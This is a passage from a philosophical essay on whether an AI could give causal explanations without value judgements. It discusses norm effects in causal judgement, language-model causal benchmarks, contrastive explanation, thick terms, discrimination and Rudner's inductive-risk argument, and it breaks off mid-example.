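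Güver and Kneer conclude that blame biases causal judgement. They also see a problem for Hitchcock and Knobe, because the collision would have happened whatever colour Mark's shirt was. This second conclusion is less clear, since Mark could also have obeyed the rule by staying off the path, and participants who imagined him doing so would have imagined no collision. As Güver and Kneer acknowledge, their findings are also compatible with the accountability reading, which does not assume that people's views about accountability are sensible.

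In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery question how much of causal thinking these vignettes represent. Nearly all such experiments describe a situation and ask for a verdict. Danks and colleagues instead let participants learn about a cause from individual cases. In the first experiment, 63 students read that a man had, out of spite, injected an unknown liquid into a hose that watered a cancer researcher's rare orchids. They then saw 48 plants one at a time, some exposed to the liquid and some not, and rated the liquid's effect. They did the same for a neutral story about a plant that might cause rashes. The pattern in the cases strongly influenced the ratings, but the story's moral content had no detectable effect. A second experiment, with 48 students and a different moral story, had the same result.

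When Danks and colleagues gave 191 other people summaries in words instead of individual cases, the moral story did raise causal ratings. When most of the exposed plants had died, for example, the average rating was 6.15 with the moral story and 4.31 with the neutral one, on a scale from −10 to 10. The first two experiments could have missed a weak effect, since Danks and colleagues calculated that they had only an 80 and a 68 per cent chance, respectively, of detecting a small one. Participants in those experiments also never had to choose between causes, so the results do not conflict with the pen vignette. But they suggest that people can estimate a causal link from data without disapproval affecting the estimate, which is what building a causal model requires.

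### Relying on a norm without endorsing it

None of these explanations makes norms part of the causal model. They differ over sentences such as "The landlord's neglect was the cause", and even there a speaker can rely on a norm without making a value judgement. The norm might be how often landlords ignore leaks, or what the housing code forbids, which Weber's anarchist professor of law could report as accurately as anyone. Neither kind of statement is normative on Russell's definition, because changing the standards would not change the frequencies or the code. The grey-shirt rule also suggests that people react to rules that hardly any of them would defend.

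Sometimes, however, people apply their own moral views. Icard and colleagues cite a study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) on abortion and euthanasia, in which people with opposing moral views made correspondingly opposed causal judgements about those who performed the acts. An AI that selected causes as these participants did would have to take a side on abortion before it could say what caused a death. It could avoid this by saying which act each side would single out. But if it gave a single answer in its own voice, it would be giving listeners a value judgement in the form of a causal claim. I think this is the strongest version of the first ground for denying that the two can be separated, but it applies only to the choice of "the" cause.

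### How language models choose

Language models learn about causes largely from text people have written, which is closer to the summaries in words than to the individual plants, so they may reproduce the effect of norms. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested earlier models on 144 stories from 20 cognitive science papers, with yes-or-no answers from 25 people for each story. They sorted the people's and the models' answers into yes, no and ambiguous. GPT-4 did best, but it agreed with people on only 43 per cent of the stories. A model that always said no would have agreed on 35 per cent.

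People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. Abnormality raised this likelihood even more for one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, but did not raise it for some small models. People, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude were more likely to name events that broke a rule than events that were merely unusual, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were more likely to name the unusual events. Nie and colleagues attribute such differences to training methods, so two systems could name different causes of the same event because their developers had trained them differently.

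Zhang and colleagues tried to make the choice explicit. They assembled 1,093 stories, most of them GPT-4o's rewrites of stories from earlier experiments, and treated the majority's answer as correct. A language model first lists the events in a story. For each one, it records whether the event contributed to the outcome and whether it was necessary or sufficient. It separately records whether the event broke a norm and whether somebody intended it. A fixed procedure then combines these entries. If the outcome needed several events together, a contributing event counts as a cause if it broke a norm or somebody intended it. Otherwise, the procedure uses timing to decide.

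The method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 64 to 71 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's from 57 to 70 per cent. Four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 66 per cent, partly because the benchmark treats a 51–49 split among the original participants as a yes or no. Most of the improvement came from the procedure, since Claude's accuracy was only 61 per cent when it recorded the causal and normative facts but had to reach its own verdict. Choosing causes as people do seems to take more than a list of the relevant facts.

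These models date from early 2025 or before, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of norms, but it does show what a separation could look like in practice. Changing the entry for "broke a norm" can change the verdict but not the causal entries. But the same language model fills in both kinds of entry from the same story, so its classification of who misbehaved could influence its classification of what was necessary.

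Some models reason better than people about causal structure when norms play no part. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares models' and people's probability judgements about small causal systems of this kind. For example, if an effect has occurred and either of two independent causes could have produced it, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Most models adjusted strongly for this, while people adjusted only weakly.

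### Giving the whole model and naming no cause

An AI could therefore describe the causal model, list the events that contributed to the child's attack and decline to say which was "the" cause. By Hitchcock and Knobe's own account, its listeners would still have everything they needed for prediction. They would lose some help in deciding what to do. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) analyse this help in detail in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*.

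In their example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbour who also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why the house caught fire. He knows about the roof and the drought, but not which of them causes fires. He thinks it equally likely that only the roof matters, that only the drought matters, that both are needed, or that either is enough. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if only the drought matters and −1 otherwise.

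In fact, the fire needed both the roof and the drought. If Alice says "because of the roof", Bob can rule out the drought as the sole cause, and keeping his roof is then worth −1 in every remaining possibility. If she says "because of the drought", he can rule out the roof as the sole cause, but keeping his roof is then worth −1/3 on average, so his reason to replace it is a third as strong. Both answers are true and exclude one possibility each, but the first is more useful to Bob.

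Alice has selected a cause based on Bob's goal, which she need not share. Harding and colleagues add a version in which Bob may want his house to burn down so that he can claim the insurance. The roof is still more useful to mention, because he would then want to keep it. Her choice resembles a conditional value judgement that, given what Bob has to decide, the roof is the cause he most needs to know about.

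The same approach covers an older example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A doctor explains a death on the road by haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a faulty brake and a town planner by tall shrubbery at the turning. Harding and colleagues think all four describe parts of one causal model to listeners who face different decisions. In the city, the council needs to hear about both exhaust and damp, because it can fund work to reduce either. A court deciding whether the landlord owes compensation needs to hear about the leak and the housing code.

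People tend to name abnormal causes, so if a neighbour tells the child's parents that damp caused the attack, the parents may infer that the flat was damper than it should have been. An AI that named no cause would give them no basis for that inference, but it could instead tell them directly, for example, that the damp breached the housing code and the exhaust was within legal limits. The parents would then know which norm was breached and could decide for themselves how much it mattered.

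It would be much harder for the AI to avoid selecting causes altogether. A complete list would include the oxygen and the diesel engine, and would be too long to read. If the AI knows what its listener has to decide, it can choose causes relevant to that decision without endorsing the listener's goal. If it does not know, it has to ask or guess. Harding and colleagues show how much can depend on the guess. If Bob might instead be deciding whether to move away from the drought, and Alice thinks the two decisions equally likely, then the roof and the drought are equally useful to mention.

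## Choosing the contrast, the variables and the words

An AI that gives its whole causal model without naming one cause has still chosen which question to answer, which variables to include, and which words to use for its findings, and those words may also praise or blame. Some critics of the separation claim argue that values enter with these choices, before anyone singles out a cause.

### What a question contrasts

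The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a "why" question is incomplete until we know which alternatives the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate an apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. Van Fraassen called the event and its alternatives a contrast class. An answer has to show why the event happened and the alternatives didn't. Adam's hunger might explain why he didn't throw the apple away, but not why he ate it rather than a pear.

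In the asthma example, suppose that admissions from the poorest district equal 10 + 5 × Exhaust + 14 × Damp. The zone lowers exhaust by 6 and the repairs lower damp by 5, so they prevent 30 and 70 admissions respectively, as before. A neighbouring district follows the same equation but has hardly any damp. Last year, roadworks kept lorries off the main road.

| | Exhaust | Damp | Admissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
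| Poorest district, this year | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Neighbouring district, this year | 10 | 1 | 74 |
| Poorest district, last year | 6 | 10 | 180 |

The poorest district has 126 more admissions than its neighbour, all because of damp, since exhaust is the same in both places. It has 20 more than last year, all because of traffic, since the damp hasn't changed. Once somebody has fixed the contrast, which cause explains the difference is a matter of fact. A landlord who says that traffic explains the difference between the two districts is wrong, whatever he values.

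The choice of contrast can still influence a debate. If a landlords' association paid for research into why admissions rose this year, the researchers could be accurate and never mention damp. Yet the repairs would prevent 70 admissions in the district, while returning traffic to last year's level would prevent only 20. The association's interests would determine the question but not the answer, as Weber would have expected.

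Some contrasts contain a norm. A parent who asks why the district has so many admissions may mean "more than it ought to have". An AI could replace the norm with a number, such as the neighbouring district's 74, and tell her it has done so. Van Fraassen concluded that explaining is an application of science, rather than part of pure science, and that it serves people's desire for particular information. A defender of the separation claim can accept this, since the desire determines only what the explainer has to explain.

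Two explanations can also share a contrast and still suggest different verdicts. Schwarz, in *Problems and Prescriptions in Psychiatric Explanation*, imagines a friend who failed an exam. She might say she failed because the exam focused on Hegel's *Science of Logic*, or because she hadn't studied it. Both explanations are true and describe the same causal structure, but the first suggests the exam was unfair and the second suggests she should have prepared better. Schwarz argues that no empirical fact makes one explanation better than the other. But the friend could give both facts and then say separately what she thinks went wrong.

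Her listeners might not separate the two so easily. Schwarz cites an analysis of 28 experiments, which found that people given biological explanations of mental illness tended to be more pessimistic about recovery. In another study, clinicians tended to think that a condition with a strong biological basis would not have a strong psychological or environmental one, even though researchers repeatedly reminded them that these causes can overlap. An AI that carefully separated causes from verdicts could therefore still influence verdicts through the causes it mentioned.

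### What stays in the background

In the city's equation, Admissions = 200 + 20 × Exhaust + 16 × Damp, the 200 is the combined effect of every cause of asthma that the modeller left out and assumed would stay the same. Suppose wood-burning stoves account for 120 of these admissions. A fuller model would then replace the 200 with 80 + 12 × Smoke, where Smoke is now 10. A modeller who thinks the council has no business telling people how to heat their homes may never consider changing the smoke level.

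The original model predicts 360 admissions with both projects in place, so it seems the city could not halve its current 560. The fuller model predicts 240 if the city also got rid of the stoves, so halving them would be possible. Both models predict that the zone would prevent 120 admissions and the repairs 80. The modeller's opinion about stoves changed what she regards as possible, but not those estimates.

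In *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement*, Statham (2018) describes a similar effect in the debate about alternative energy. The website ProCon.org had collected 19 arguments that alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels and 18 that it cannot. Statham represented the disagreement in causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, with variables such as prices, government subsidies, and environmental and health costs. Someone who thinks that nobody should change a variable regards its present value as the only serious possibility, and so has no reason to include other values in the model. Views about whether governments *should* subsidise renewables can therefore affect whether people include subsidies in the model, and so whether they conclude that renewables *can* replace fossil fuels.

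Statham argues that a larger model, with every variable that anyone in the debate wants to change, would not end the disagreement, because people also assess some of the variables differently. Environmental and health costs are an example, since there is probably no value-neutral way to measure them. This is a good reason not to put a single variable called "cost" into a causal model. An AI could instead predict deaths, hospital admissions and hectares of lost habitat, and let its users decide how much each matters. It would still have to choose which effects to predict. Gazar, Borsuk and Calder (2024), in *Causal inference to scope environmental impact assessment of renewable energy projects*, point out that environmental impact assessments depend on subjective judgements about how far a system extends and which impacts to consider.

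Statham treats the choice of model as a question about method, not about what causation is. In the most extreme disagreements, people want an economy with a different causal structure, so they may reject any model that takes the present structure for granted. But wanting a different economy is a judgement about what to bring about, and people who disagree about that could still agree about how the present economy works.

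Values may also influence which background conditions people imagine changing. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe discusses a case in which Samantha's genes make her illiterate only while a background condition holds. Suppose, for example, that her genes give her red hair and schools refuse to teach red-haired children. People tend to ask whether the connection would survive without the background condition, see that it wouldn't, and deny that her genes really caused her illiteracy. Knobe argues that they do this because of how they evaluate the condition, not only how probable they think it is. Yet someone who approved of the schools' policy could agree that her genes make a difference under the policy and would make none without it. An AI that reported both facts would have left out nothing in the causal model about her case.

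### How much detail a model needs

A modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the variables. *Race, Causation, and Underdetermination*, a conference abstract, uses the term "macro-variable" for a variable that summarises many smaller ones, as a gas's temperature summarises the state of its particles. Damp is also a macro-variable, since it covers both mould and condensation. Suppose that only mould causes asthma and that the city's 10 points of damp are half mould and half condensation. Each point of mould then accounts for 32 admissions. Repairs that remove 5 points of damp prevent 80 admissions if they remove equal amounts of each, 160 if they remove only mould, and none if they remove only condensation.

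The figure of 80 is therefore right for the planned repairs but could badly mislead a council that switched to a cheaper method. This limits how coarse a model can be, whatever the modeller values. Within that limit, the right level of detail depends on what people want to know. For example, city-wide totals would be useless to a council member who cared most about the poorest district.

Researchers who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms face the same choice, even though they can inspect and change every number inside the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that "precision" itself needs a measure. Someone may need a very precise explanation to guarantee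 that a critical system is safe, but a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer the network. An explanation at maximum precision would also include a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ideal explanation depends on the interpreter's values.

Their own definition of a faithful explanation suggests a more limited conclusion. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes match the network's activations (the numbers it computes) at each layer, so predicting the right outputs isn't enough. Once a researcher has chosen a level of precision and a way of measuring it, someone with completely different aims should get the same result when checking her explanation. Her aims determine how close a match she needs, but the actual match depends on the network. The claim "If you want to guarantee safety, you need at least this much precision" is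 a conditional value judgement.

Loftus (2024), in *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, likewise argues that a model's fitness depends on its users' goals. Classical mechanics works well for controlling a car but would fail for a rocket near the speed of light. But Loftus stresses that experiments can refute a causal model, however useful people hoped it would be.

### Whether "neglect" can be taken apart

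"The landlord's neglect caused the attacks" seems to explain and condemn at once. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that historians use thick terms in this way, for instance when they write that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be split into a description, such as "causing deep suffering", and a verdict that this is wrong. Surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel, and someone who corrupts a gifted young person into never using her talent may be cruel without causing any obvious pain. Following the philosopher John McDowell, Putnam held that people can apply such a word to new cases only if they can at least imagine sharing the evaluative point of view behind it.

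One reply draws on Nagel's point about anaemia, that judging that something meets a standard is different from endorsing the standard. The same distinction can apply to thick terms. An atheist historian can learn which remarks a medieval court would have counted as blasphemous, and can explain a man's arrest by his blasphemy, without thinking that blasphemy is wrong. She imagines the court's point of view, as Putnam requires, but doesn't adopt it.

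A more demanding test is to remove the thick term and see whether the explanation gets worse. Suppose the landlord learned about a leak in March, had the money to repair it and did nothing. By November the flat was damp and a child living there had suffered several asthma attacks. The tenants stopped paying rent, and a court later ordered the landlord to compensate them.

| Replacement for "the landlord's neglect" | What it helps to explain | How it differs from "neglect" |
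| --- | --- | --- |
| He did not repair the leak | The damp and the attacks | It would also be true if nobody had told him |
| He knew about the leak, could afford the repair and did not make it | Why one more reminder might not have helped | It would also be true if the tenants had asked him to wait |
| He broke the housing code | The court's order | A code might say nothing about damp |
| The tenants believed that he had wronged them | The rent strike | They could have been mistaken |

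Each of these replacements explains its outcome at least as well as "neglect" did, though none means the same thing, so Putnam may be right that the word has no exact substitute. The second is more useful than "neglect" to a council that wants to prevent further attacks, because a landlord who doesn't know about a leak needs information, while one who knows may need the threat of a fine. An AI could give all four and then either add the verdict that the landlord behaved badly or leave it to others. The replacements don't settle whether his wrongdoing could itself have caused the rent strike, apart from the tenants' belief in it, because that is a question about moral facts.

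General claims are harder to rewrite. Suppose a study finds that tenants of neglectful landlords have twice as many asthma attacks as other tenants. Neglect can mean ignoring a leak, painting over mould or never servicing a boiler, and nobody could list every form of it in advance. The researchers could ask a panel of housing inspectors to classify the landlords, and report their finding as one about "landlords the panel called neglectful". They wouldn't have to agree with the panel, but they would need people who can make evaluative judgements, or an AI that had learned to predict those judgements. Their finding might also no longer hold if the panel's standards changed.

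### Well-being and other mixed claims

Nagel's distinction works best when people have already settled on a standard. Physiologists mostly agree on what anaemia is, but people disagree about what it means for a life to go well. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical generalisation about something whose definition relies on a normative standard. Her examples of such things include well-being, health and freedom.

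Suppose the city moves families from damp flats in the centre to dry ones on the outskirts. The children's asthma attacks fall from four a year to one, but their average satisfaction with life falls from 7 to 6 out of 10 because they miss their friends. "Rehousing improves children's well-being" is true if well-being means physical health and false if it means satisfaction with life. A researcher who reports the claim without defining well-being makes a value judgement for her readers, perhaps without noticing.

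She could avoid this by making two conditional statements, one for each definition. Alexandrova argues that scientists should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them. According to *Values in Science* (2023), a reply to her, she also thinks that science would lose knowledge by turning these claims into conditional statements. In the rehousing case it is hard to see what would be lost, since the two statements contain both results and both definitions. Knowledge might be lost if researchers then stopped asking which definition was better. For example, interviews with the families could show that neither definition captured what mattered to them, but a researcher who left the choice of definition to others might never hold those interviews.

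Alexandrova proposes three rules for using mixed claims. Researchers should uncover the value judgements in their methods and measures, check whether those judgements hold up when people disagree, and consult the people concerned. An AI could follow these rules without choosing a definition itself. It could report that rehousing reduces asthma attacks but lowers life satisfaction, and ask the families which result they care about more.

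### Responsibility for poverty

Explanations of poverty raise similar disputes, with higher political stakes. In *A Job for Philosophers*, Zheng (2018) contrasts explanations that cite poor people's traits and behaviour, such as a lack of effort, with those that cite their circumstances, such as low wages and discrimination. Surveys in dozens of countries have found patterns in who prefers which kind of explanation. For example, middle-class people are more likely than working-class people in the same society to cite individual traits.

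Zheng thinks that moral expectations produce some of these differences. She adopts Maria Kronfeldner's theory that people select as causes the factors they are willing and prepared to change, and treat the others as mere conditions. Saying that wealthy people cause drug abuse sounds odd, on Zheng's account, because hardly anyone expects them to give up their wealth to pay for rehabilitation centres, and it would sound less odd if people did. Moral philosophers and activists who change such expectations therefore also change which causal explanations people accept.

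Much of this is about selecting causes, and Zheng says that her claims do not concern the actual causal structure of poverty. She acknowledges the common view that once people have fixed the context of an inquiry, there is an objective way to select causes within it. But she sometimes goes further, writing that whether social benefits actually cause more poverty depends partly on moral beliefs about the proper role of government. This seems wrong if it means that moral beliefs affect the answer to a question about an intervention. If a 10 per cent increase in benefits would lead some people to work less and end up poorer, it would do so whatever anyone thought about the government's responsibilities.

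Zheng's evidence is more persuasive about how people form causal beliefs. In Buenos Aires, the state gave some squatters legal title to their land. Who received it depended on whether the original owners would accept compensation, so the squatters with and without titles were otherwise much alike. Those who received titles were significantly more likely to believe that people who work harder end up better off. This suggests that people's interests can influence their causal beliefs, and that an AI trained on human writing might pick up the beliefs of those who write the most. But it doesn't show that testing whether hard work makes people better off requires taking a side.

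### Discrimination as an effect of race

Discrimination is a harder case because many people define it as a kind of causation. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes a test from a US Supreme Court decision, under which an outcome happened "because of" sex if it would not have happened but for the person's sex. If discrimination is only this, researchers should be able to detect it without making value judgements.

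The philosopher Lily Hu calls this assumption the separability thesis and rejects it. Her fullest argument is in *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena* (2026), a workshop draft that she describes as very rough. In one of her examples, a company mostly hires people its employees refer, and people's social networks are racially segregated. Suppose the employees, who are mostly white, refer 40 of 100 qualified white job-seekers and 20 of 100 equally qualified Black ones. The company hires half of those with referrals and nobody else, so it hires 20 per cent of the white job-seekers and 10 per cent of the Black ones. Researchers find this gap of 10 percentage points if they let referrals vary with race, but no gap if they hold referrals fixed by comparing only people who have one.

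Hu argues that the data don't determine which comparison gives the effect of race. The researchers need to decide whether segregated friendships are part of how race affects hiring or a separate factor correlated with race. She thinks this requires a theory of how racial inequality arises, which will include moral judgements about who is responsible for it. Asking for the "direct" effect of race doesn't help. Even an openly racist employer rejects people through an intermediate step, such as his hostility or distrust, so a researcher who removed every such step would find no effect. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) similarly argues that the distinction between direct and indirect effects of race is ambiguous until somebody answers normative questions about what race and discrimination are.

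An AI could report both that there is a 10-point gap overall and that there is no gap among people with referrals. Hu would object that an effect which depends on the choice of model can't settle whether the company discriminated. She seems right, and this is a good reason not to infer discrimination directly from a causal estimate. But the separation claim does not assume that discrimination is a purely causal notion. The AI could explain how the gap arises without deciding whether it is unjust, and leave a court to decide whether hiring by referral counts as discrimination.

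It is also unclear what it would mean to change someone's race and nothing else. A cause is supposed to make a difference while other things stay equal, but Hu (2026) observes in *Racial difference and difference-making* that most scholars now think social differences partly define race. Audit studies try to get round this problem, for example by sending employers matching applications with different names. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* objects that these studies reduce race to its outward signs and that, because "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, measuring the effect of those signs cannot detect it.

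This objection does not undermine the experimental result. If employers call back fewer applicants with one set of names, then changing the names changed the employers' decisions, and researchers can say so without a theory of race. They do need such a theory before they can call the result "the effect of race", and they need a moral view before they can call it wrongful. But a finding about names on applications explains only a small part of racial inequality. *Race, Causation, and Underdetermination* suggests agnosticism as another option for the larger question, because the social sciences do not settle how far races are causes at all. An AI could also remain agnostic instead of using a moral view to answer what the evidence leaves open.

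Hu's draft also raises a worry that would remain even if separation were possible in principle. Studies of police stops usually hold fixed an officer's perception of suspicious behaviour, treating it as separate from his perception of race. This assumes that the two perceptions are distinct, which is at least partly an empirical matter. It also assumes that officers may properly act on their suspicions, which is a value judgement. If such a study finds that race did not cause a difference in stops, residents who find the stops demeaning may have to present their complaint as a criticism of the model before anyone will listen. Hu doubts that many non-experts could do this. An AI could make it easier by listing what it held fixed and showing how the estimate changed when it let each item vary. Residents could then object to the treatment of suspicion without having to find it in the equations.

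## Deciding when a causal claim is well enough supported

Even if an AI stated its contrast, avoided words such as "neglect" and listed everything it held fixed, it would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough to say that damp causes asthma. It could err by making a false claim or by withholding a true one. This inductive risk is the third ground for denying the separation claim, because deciding how much risk to accept seems to require judging how bad each error would be.

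### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some weaker arguments. Choosing one problem over another may take a value judgement, but defenders of value-free science could reply, as Weber had, that this choice comes before the science. Scientists also have biases like everyone else, but the defenders could call these a fault to minimise. Rudner looked for a value judgement that belongs to scientific method itself:

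- Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
- Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
- To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
- How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
- Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

In one of his examples, we would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before accepting that claim, because a mistake could kill people, but we would accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

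Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts that she will wrongly report an effect in about one in 20 tests where none exists. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

### Calculating the threshold

Rudner's fourth premise can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that damp causes the attacks, *F* the cost of stating this if it is false, and *M* the cost of withholding it if it is true. Stating the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and withholding it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Stating it is better when the first is smaller:

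(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose that *p* is 0.6. If the council would respond to the claim by lending families dehumidifiers, asserting a false claim would waste a little money, but withholding a true one would leave children ill. The harms of these two errors might be rated 1 and 9. Suppose instead that the council would demolish the flats, and that a trial due to finish next month will settle the question. Asserting a false claim would then be much worse than a short delay, so the ratings might be 9 and 1.

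| Cost of a false claim (*F*) | Cost of a withheld truth (*M*) | Threshold | Expected cost of stating | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.4 | State it |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Withhold it |

The evidence is the same in both rows. Two researchers who agreed on every observation and on the probability could therefore disagree about whether to tell the council that damp causes asthma.

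How bad each error would be affects the threshold for stating the claim, but not the probability *p* that the claim is true. In *Evidence and Value Freedom*, Sober derives a more general version of this inequality and asks whether anyone could use it in reverse, to learn about probabilities from values. Suppose an infallible guru told a researcher that she ought to state the claim, and that stating it if it were false would be nine times as bad as withholding it if it were true. She could then infer that *p* was above 0.9. Without a guru, she would have to know something about *p* before she could tell that stating the claim was better.

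There is an exception when one choice is better whatever the facts are. The philosopher William James argued that some people benefit from believing in God whether or not God exists. Because they benefit either way, they can decide that believing is better for them without estimating the probability that God exists, but the benefit is also no evidence that God exists. Sober concludes that ethical judgements cannot supply new information about how probable a claim is. For example, a researcher can find out whether a drug is safe without having any view on whether doctors should withhold unsafe drugs.

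### Choices inside a study

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued that the consequences of error matter well before the conclusion is announced, so a scientist could not avoid considering them by handing that last step to somebody else. Philosophers had tried to reserve the testing of hypotheses, which they called the context of justification, for reason and evidence alone. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argued that values could not be completely excluded even there.

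Heather Douglas's main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, lists three choices that Douglas found in this research. The scientists had to set a significance level, interpret ambiguous data, and choose between a model with a safe dose and one in which even the smallest doses carry some risk. Regulators might shut down useful industries if the scientists wrongly found dioxins dangerous, while the public would remain exposed if they wrongly found them safe.

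Something similar could happen in the city if researchers compared 200 damp homes with 200 dry ones. Suppose they find 30 clear asthma attacks in the damp homes and 20 in the dry ones, plus 10 hospital records from the damp homes that could describe either asthma or bronchitis. Damp homes have twice as many attacks as dry ones if the researchers count these records as asthma, and one and a half times as many if they leave them out. A researcher who most fears overlooking a hazard has a reason to count them, while one who most fears needless repairs has a reason to leave them out. A council that receives only the final estimate cannot undo this choice by adjusting its own threshold.

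Betz distinguishes two arguments. The first is that scientists *cannot* make such choices without value judgements. This is doubtful, because a researcher could roll a die to decide whether to count the records, and it isn't clear which moral view she would be relying on. The second, which Betz attributes to Douglas and thinks stronger, is that scientists *should not* make such choices without value judgements. People rely on what scientists tell them, so a scientist who could foresee serious harm from an error and rolled a die anyway would be acting irresponsibly. But even if the second argument is right, it does not refute the separation claim, which is about what is possible.

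### Reporting probabilities and accepting nothing

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 by denying the first premise. He held that scientists do not accept or reject hypotheses, but only assign probabilities to them. An AI that followed his advice would tell the council only that the probability is 0.6. The council could then apply a threshold of 0.1 for dehumidifiers and 0.9 for demolition. This is also practical, because one report can serve people who have very different amounts at stake.

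Rudner had already considered this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.6, and has had to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Douglas agreed, and thought that treating some uncertainty about a probability as too small to matter was always a moral judgement.

How much this matters depends on what the AI reports. Suppose it gets a probability of 0.5 if it leaves out the ambiguous records and 0.7 if it counts them. It can report both figures, and the choice between them would change a council's decision only if the council's threshold for acting lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Such a council considers making a false claim between 1 and about 2.3 times as bad as withholding a true one. The AI can work out this range without deciding how bad either error is.

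It cannot do this for every choice it has made, because there are too many. At some point it has to treat the remaining ones as unimportant, and Rudner and Douglas have a point here. Jeffrey's reply still has defenders, including Hatchwell, who draws on theories of rational belief in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

### Accepting a claim for the purposes of inquiry

Isaac Levi kept Rudner's first premise but denied the fourth. He argued that accepting a proposition is different from acting on it, and that ethical values should not affect whether a scientist accepts it. A scientist might use standards internal to inquiry, which weigh the value of an informative answer against the risk of a false one. She could, for example, require a probability of 0.95 for any causal claim, whether it concerned belt buckles or poison. If the probability that damp causes asthma were 0.6, she would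 not accept the claim, but the council could still lend out dehumidifiers.

Requiring a probability of 0.95 treats a false belief as 19 times as bad as a missed truth, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. But this comparison counts only setbacks to inquiry, not harms to children or landlords, so it involves only cognitive values, which the separation claim allows. Levi's distinction works less well for what a scientist tells a council than for what she believes, because telling the council something is an act. If she knows that the council will demolish the flats once she announces that damp causes asthma, she cannot treat her announcement as a purely intellectual matter.

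### Hedging until little doubt remains

Betz accepts that scientists under uncertainty could not choose between plain hypotheses, such as "dioxins cause cancer" and "dioxins do not cause cancer", without substantial inductive risks. But he denies that advisers have to choose. They can report a range, say that something is possible or that nobody has refuted it, or put a doubtful assumption into an "if" clause. He criticises the debate for assuming that uncertainty can be expressed only as a probability, which the evidence may not support either.

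Everyone relies on some findings, such as that plutonium is toxic and that Africa is larger than Australia, without worrying about inductive risk. Betz thinks the possibility that these are false has no practical bearing. He therefore wants scientists to weaken their advice until it is as certain as these findings. In the extreme case, they would admit that they do not know what a policy would do.

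His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding, and the level determines what kind of statement authors should make. If they understand a process poorly, they can say so. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they can report only the direction. At the highest level, they can give a full probability distribution.

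This seems a good answer to Douglas's worry about uncertain probabilities, since a statement such as "our two methods gave 0.5 and 0.7" can be practically certain even if neither figure is. But hedging can make a statement less informative. Damp certainly *may* cause asthma, but the council knew that before it commissioned the research. Someone has to decide when a statement is hedged enough to be safe but still informative enough to be worth making. Betz also concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, though he regards this as a practical obstacle to an ideal they can still approach.

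Advisers may not be free to choose the form of their answer. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by considering the form in which scientists must communicate their results. Suppose a council's template offers only "likely", "unlikely" and "unknown". An adviser who thinks a causal claim has a probability of 0.6 must choose between "likely" and "unknown", and she may well consider what the council will do with her answer. A survey article, *Inductive Risk*, describes a reading on which the argument poses only a limited challenge to the value-free ideal. On that reading, it applies mainly where accepting or rejecting a claim has foreseeable practical consequences, and where scientists have good reason not to withhold judgement or leave it to others. Advice to a council would often meet both conditions.

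### What an AI's probability can contain

The probabilities an AI reports depend on choices its developers made before anyone used it. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives the example of Nora, a competent job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. The explanation may lie in her CV, but also in the training data, the way the system learned, the features that represent her, or the loss function, which is the formula that penalises errors during training. The system might have recommended her if its developers had chosen differently at any of these stages.

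A loss function can even hide a value judgement inside a probability. Suppose developers train an AI to report a probability *r* and penalise it by the square of its error. If they treat both kinds of error alike, its best policy is to report the true probability. But if they care more about missed hazards, they might multiply the penalty by 9 whenever the hazard is real. The expected penalty is then:

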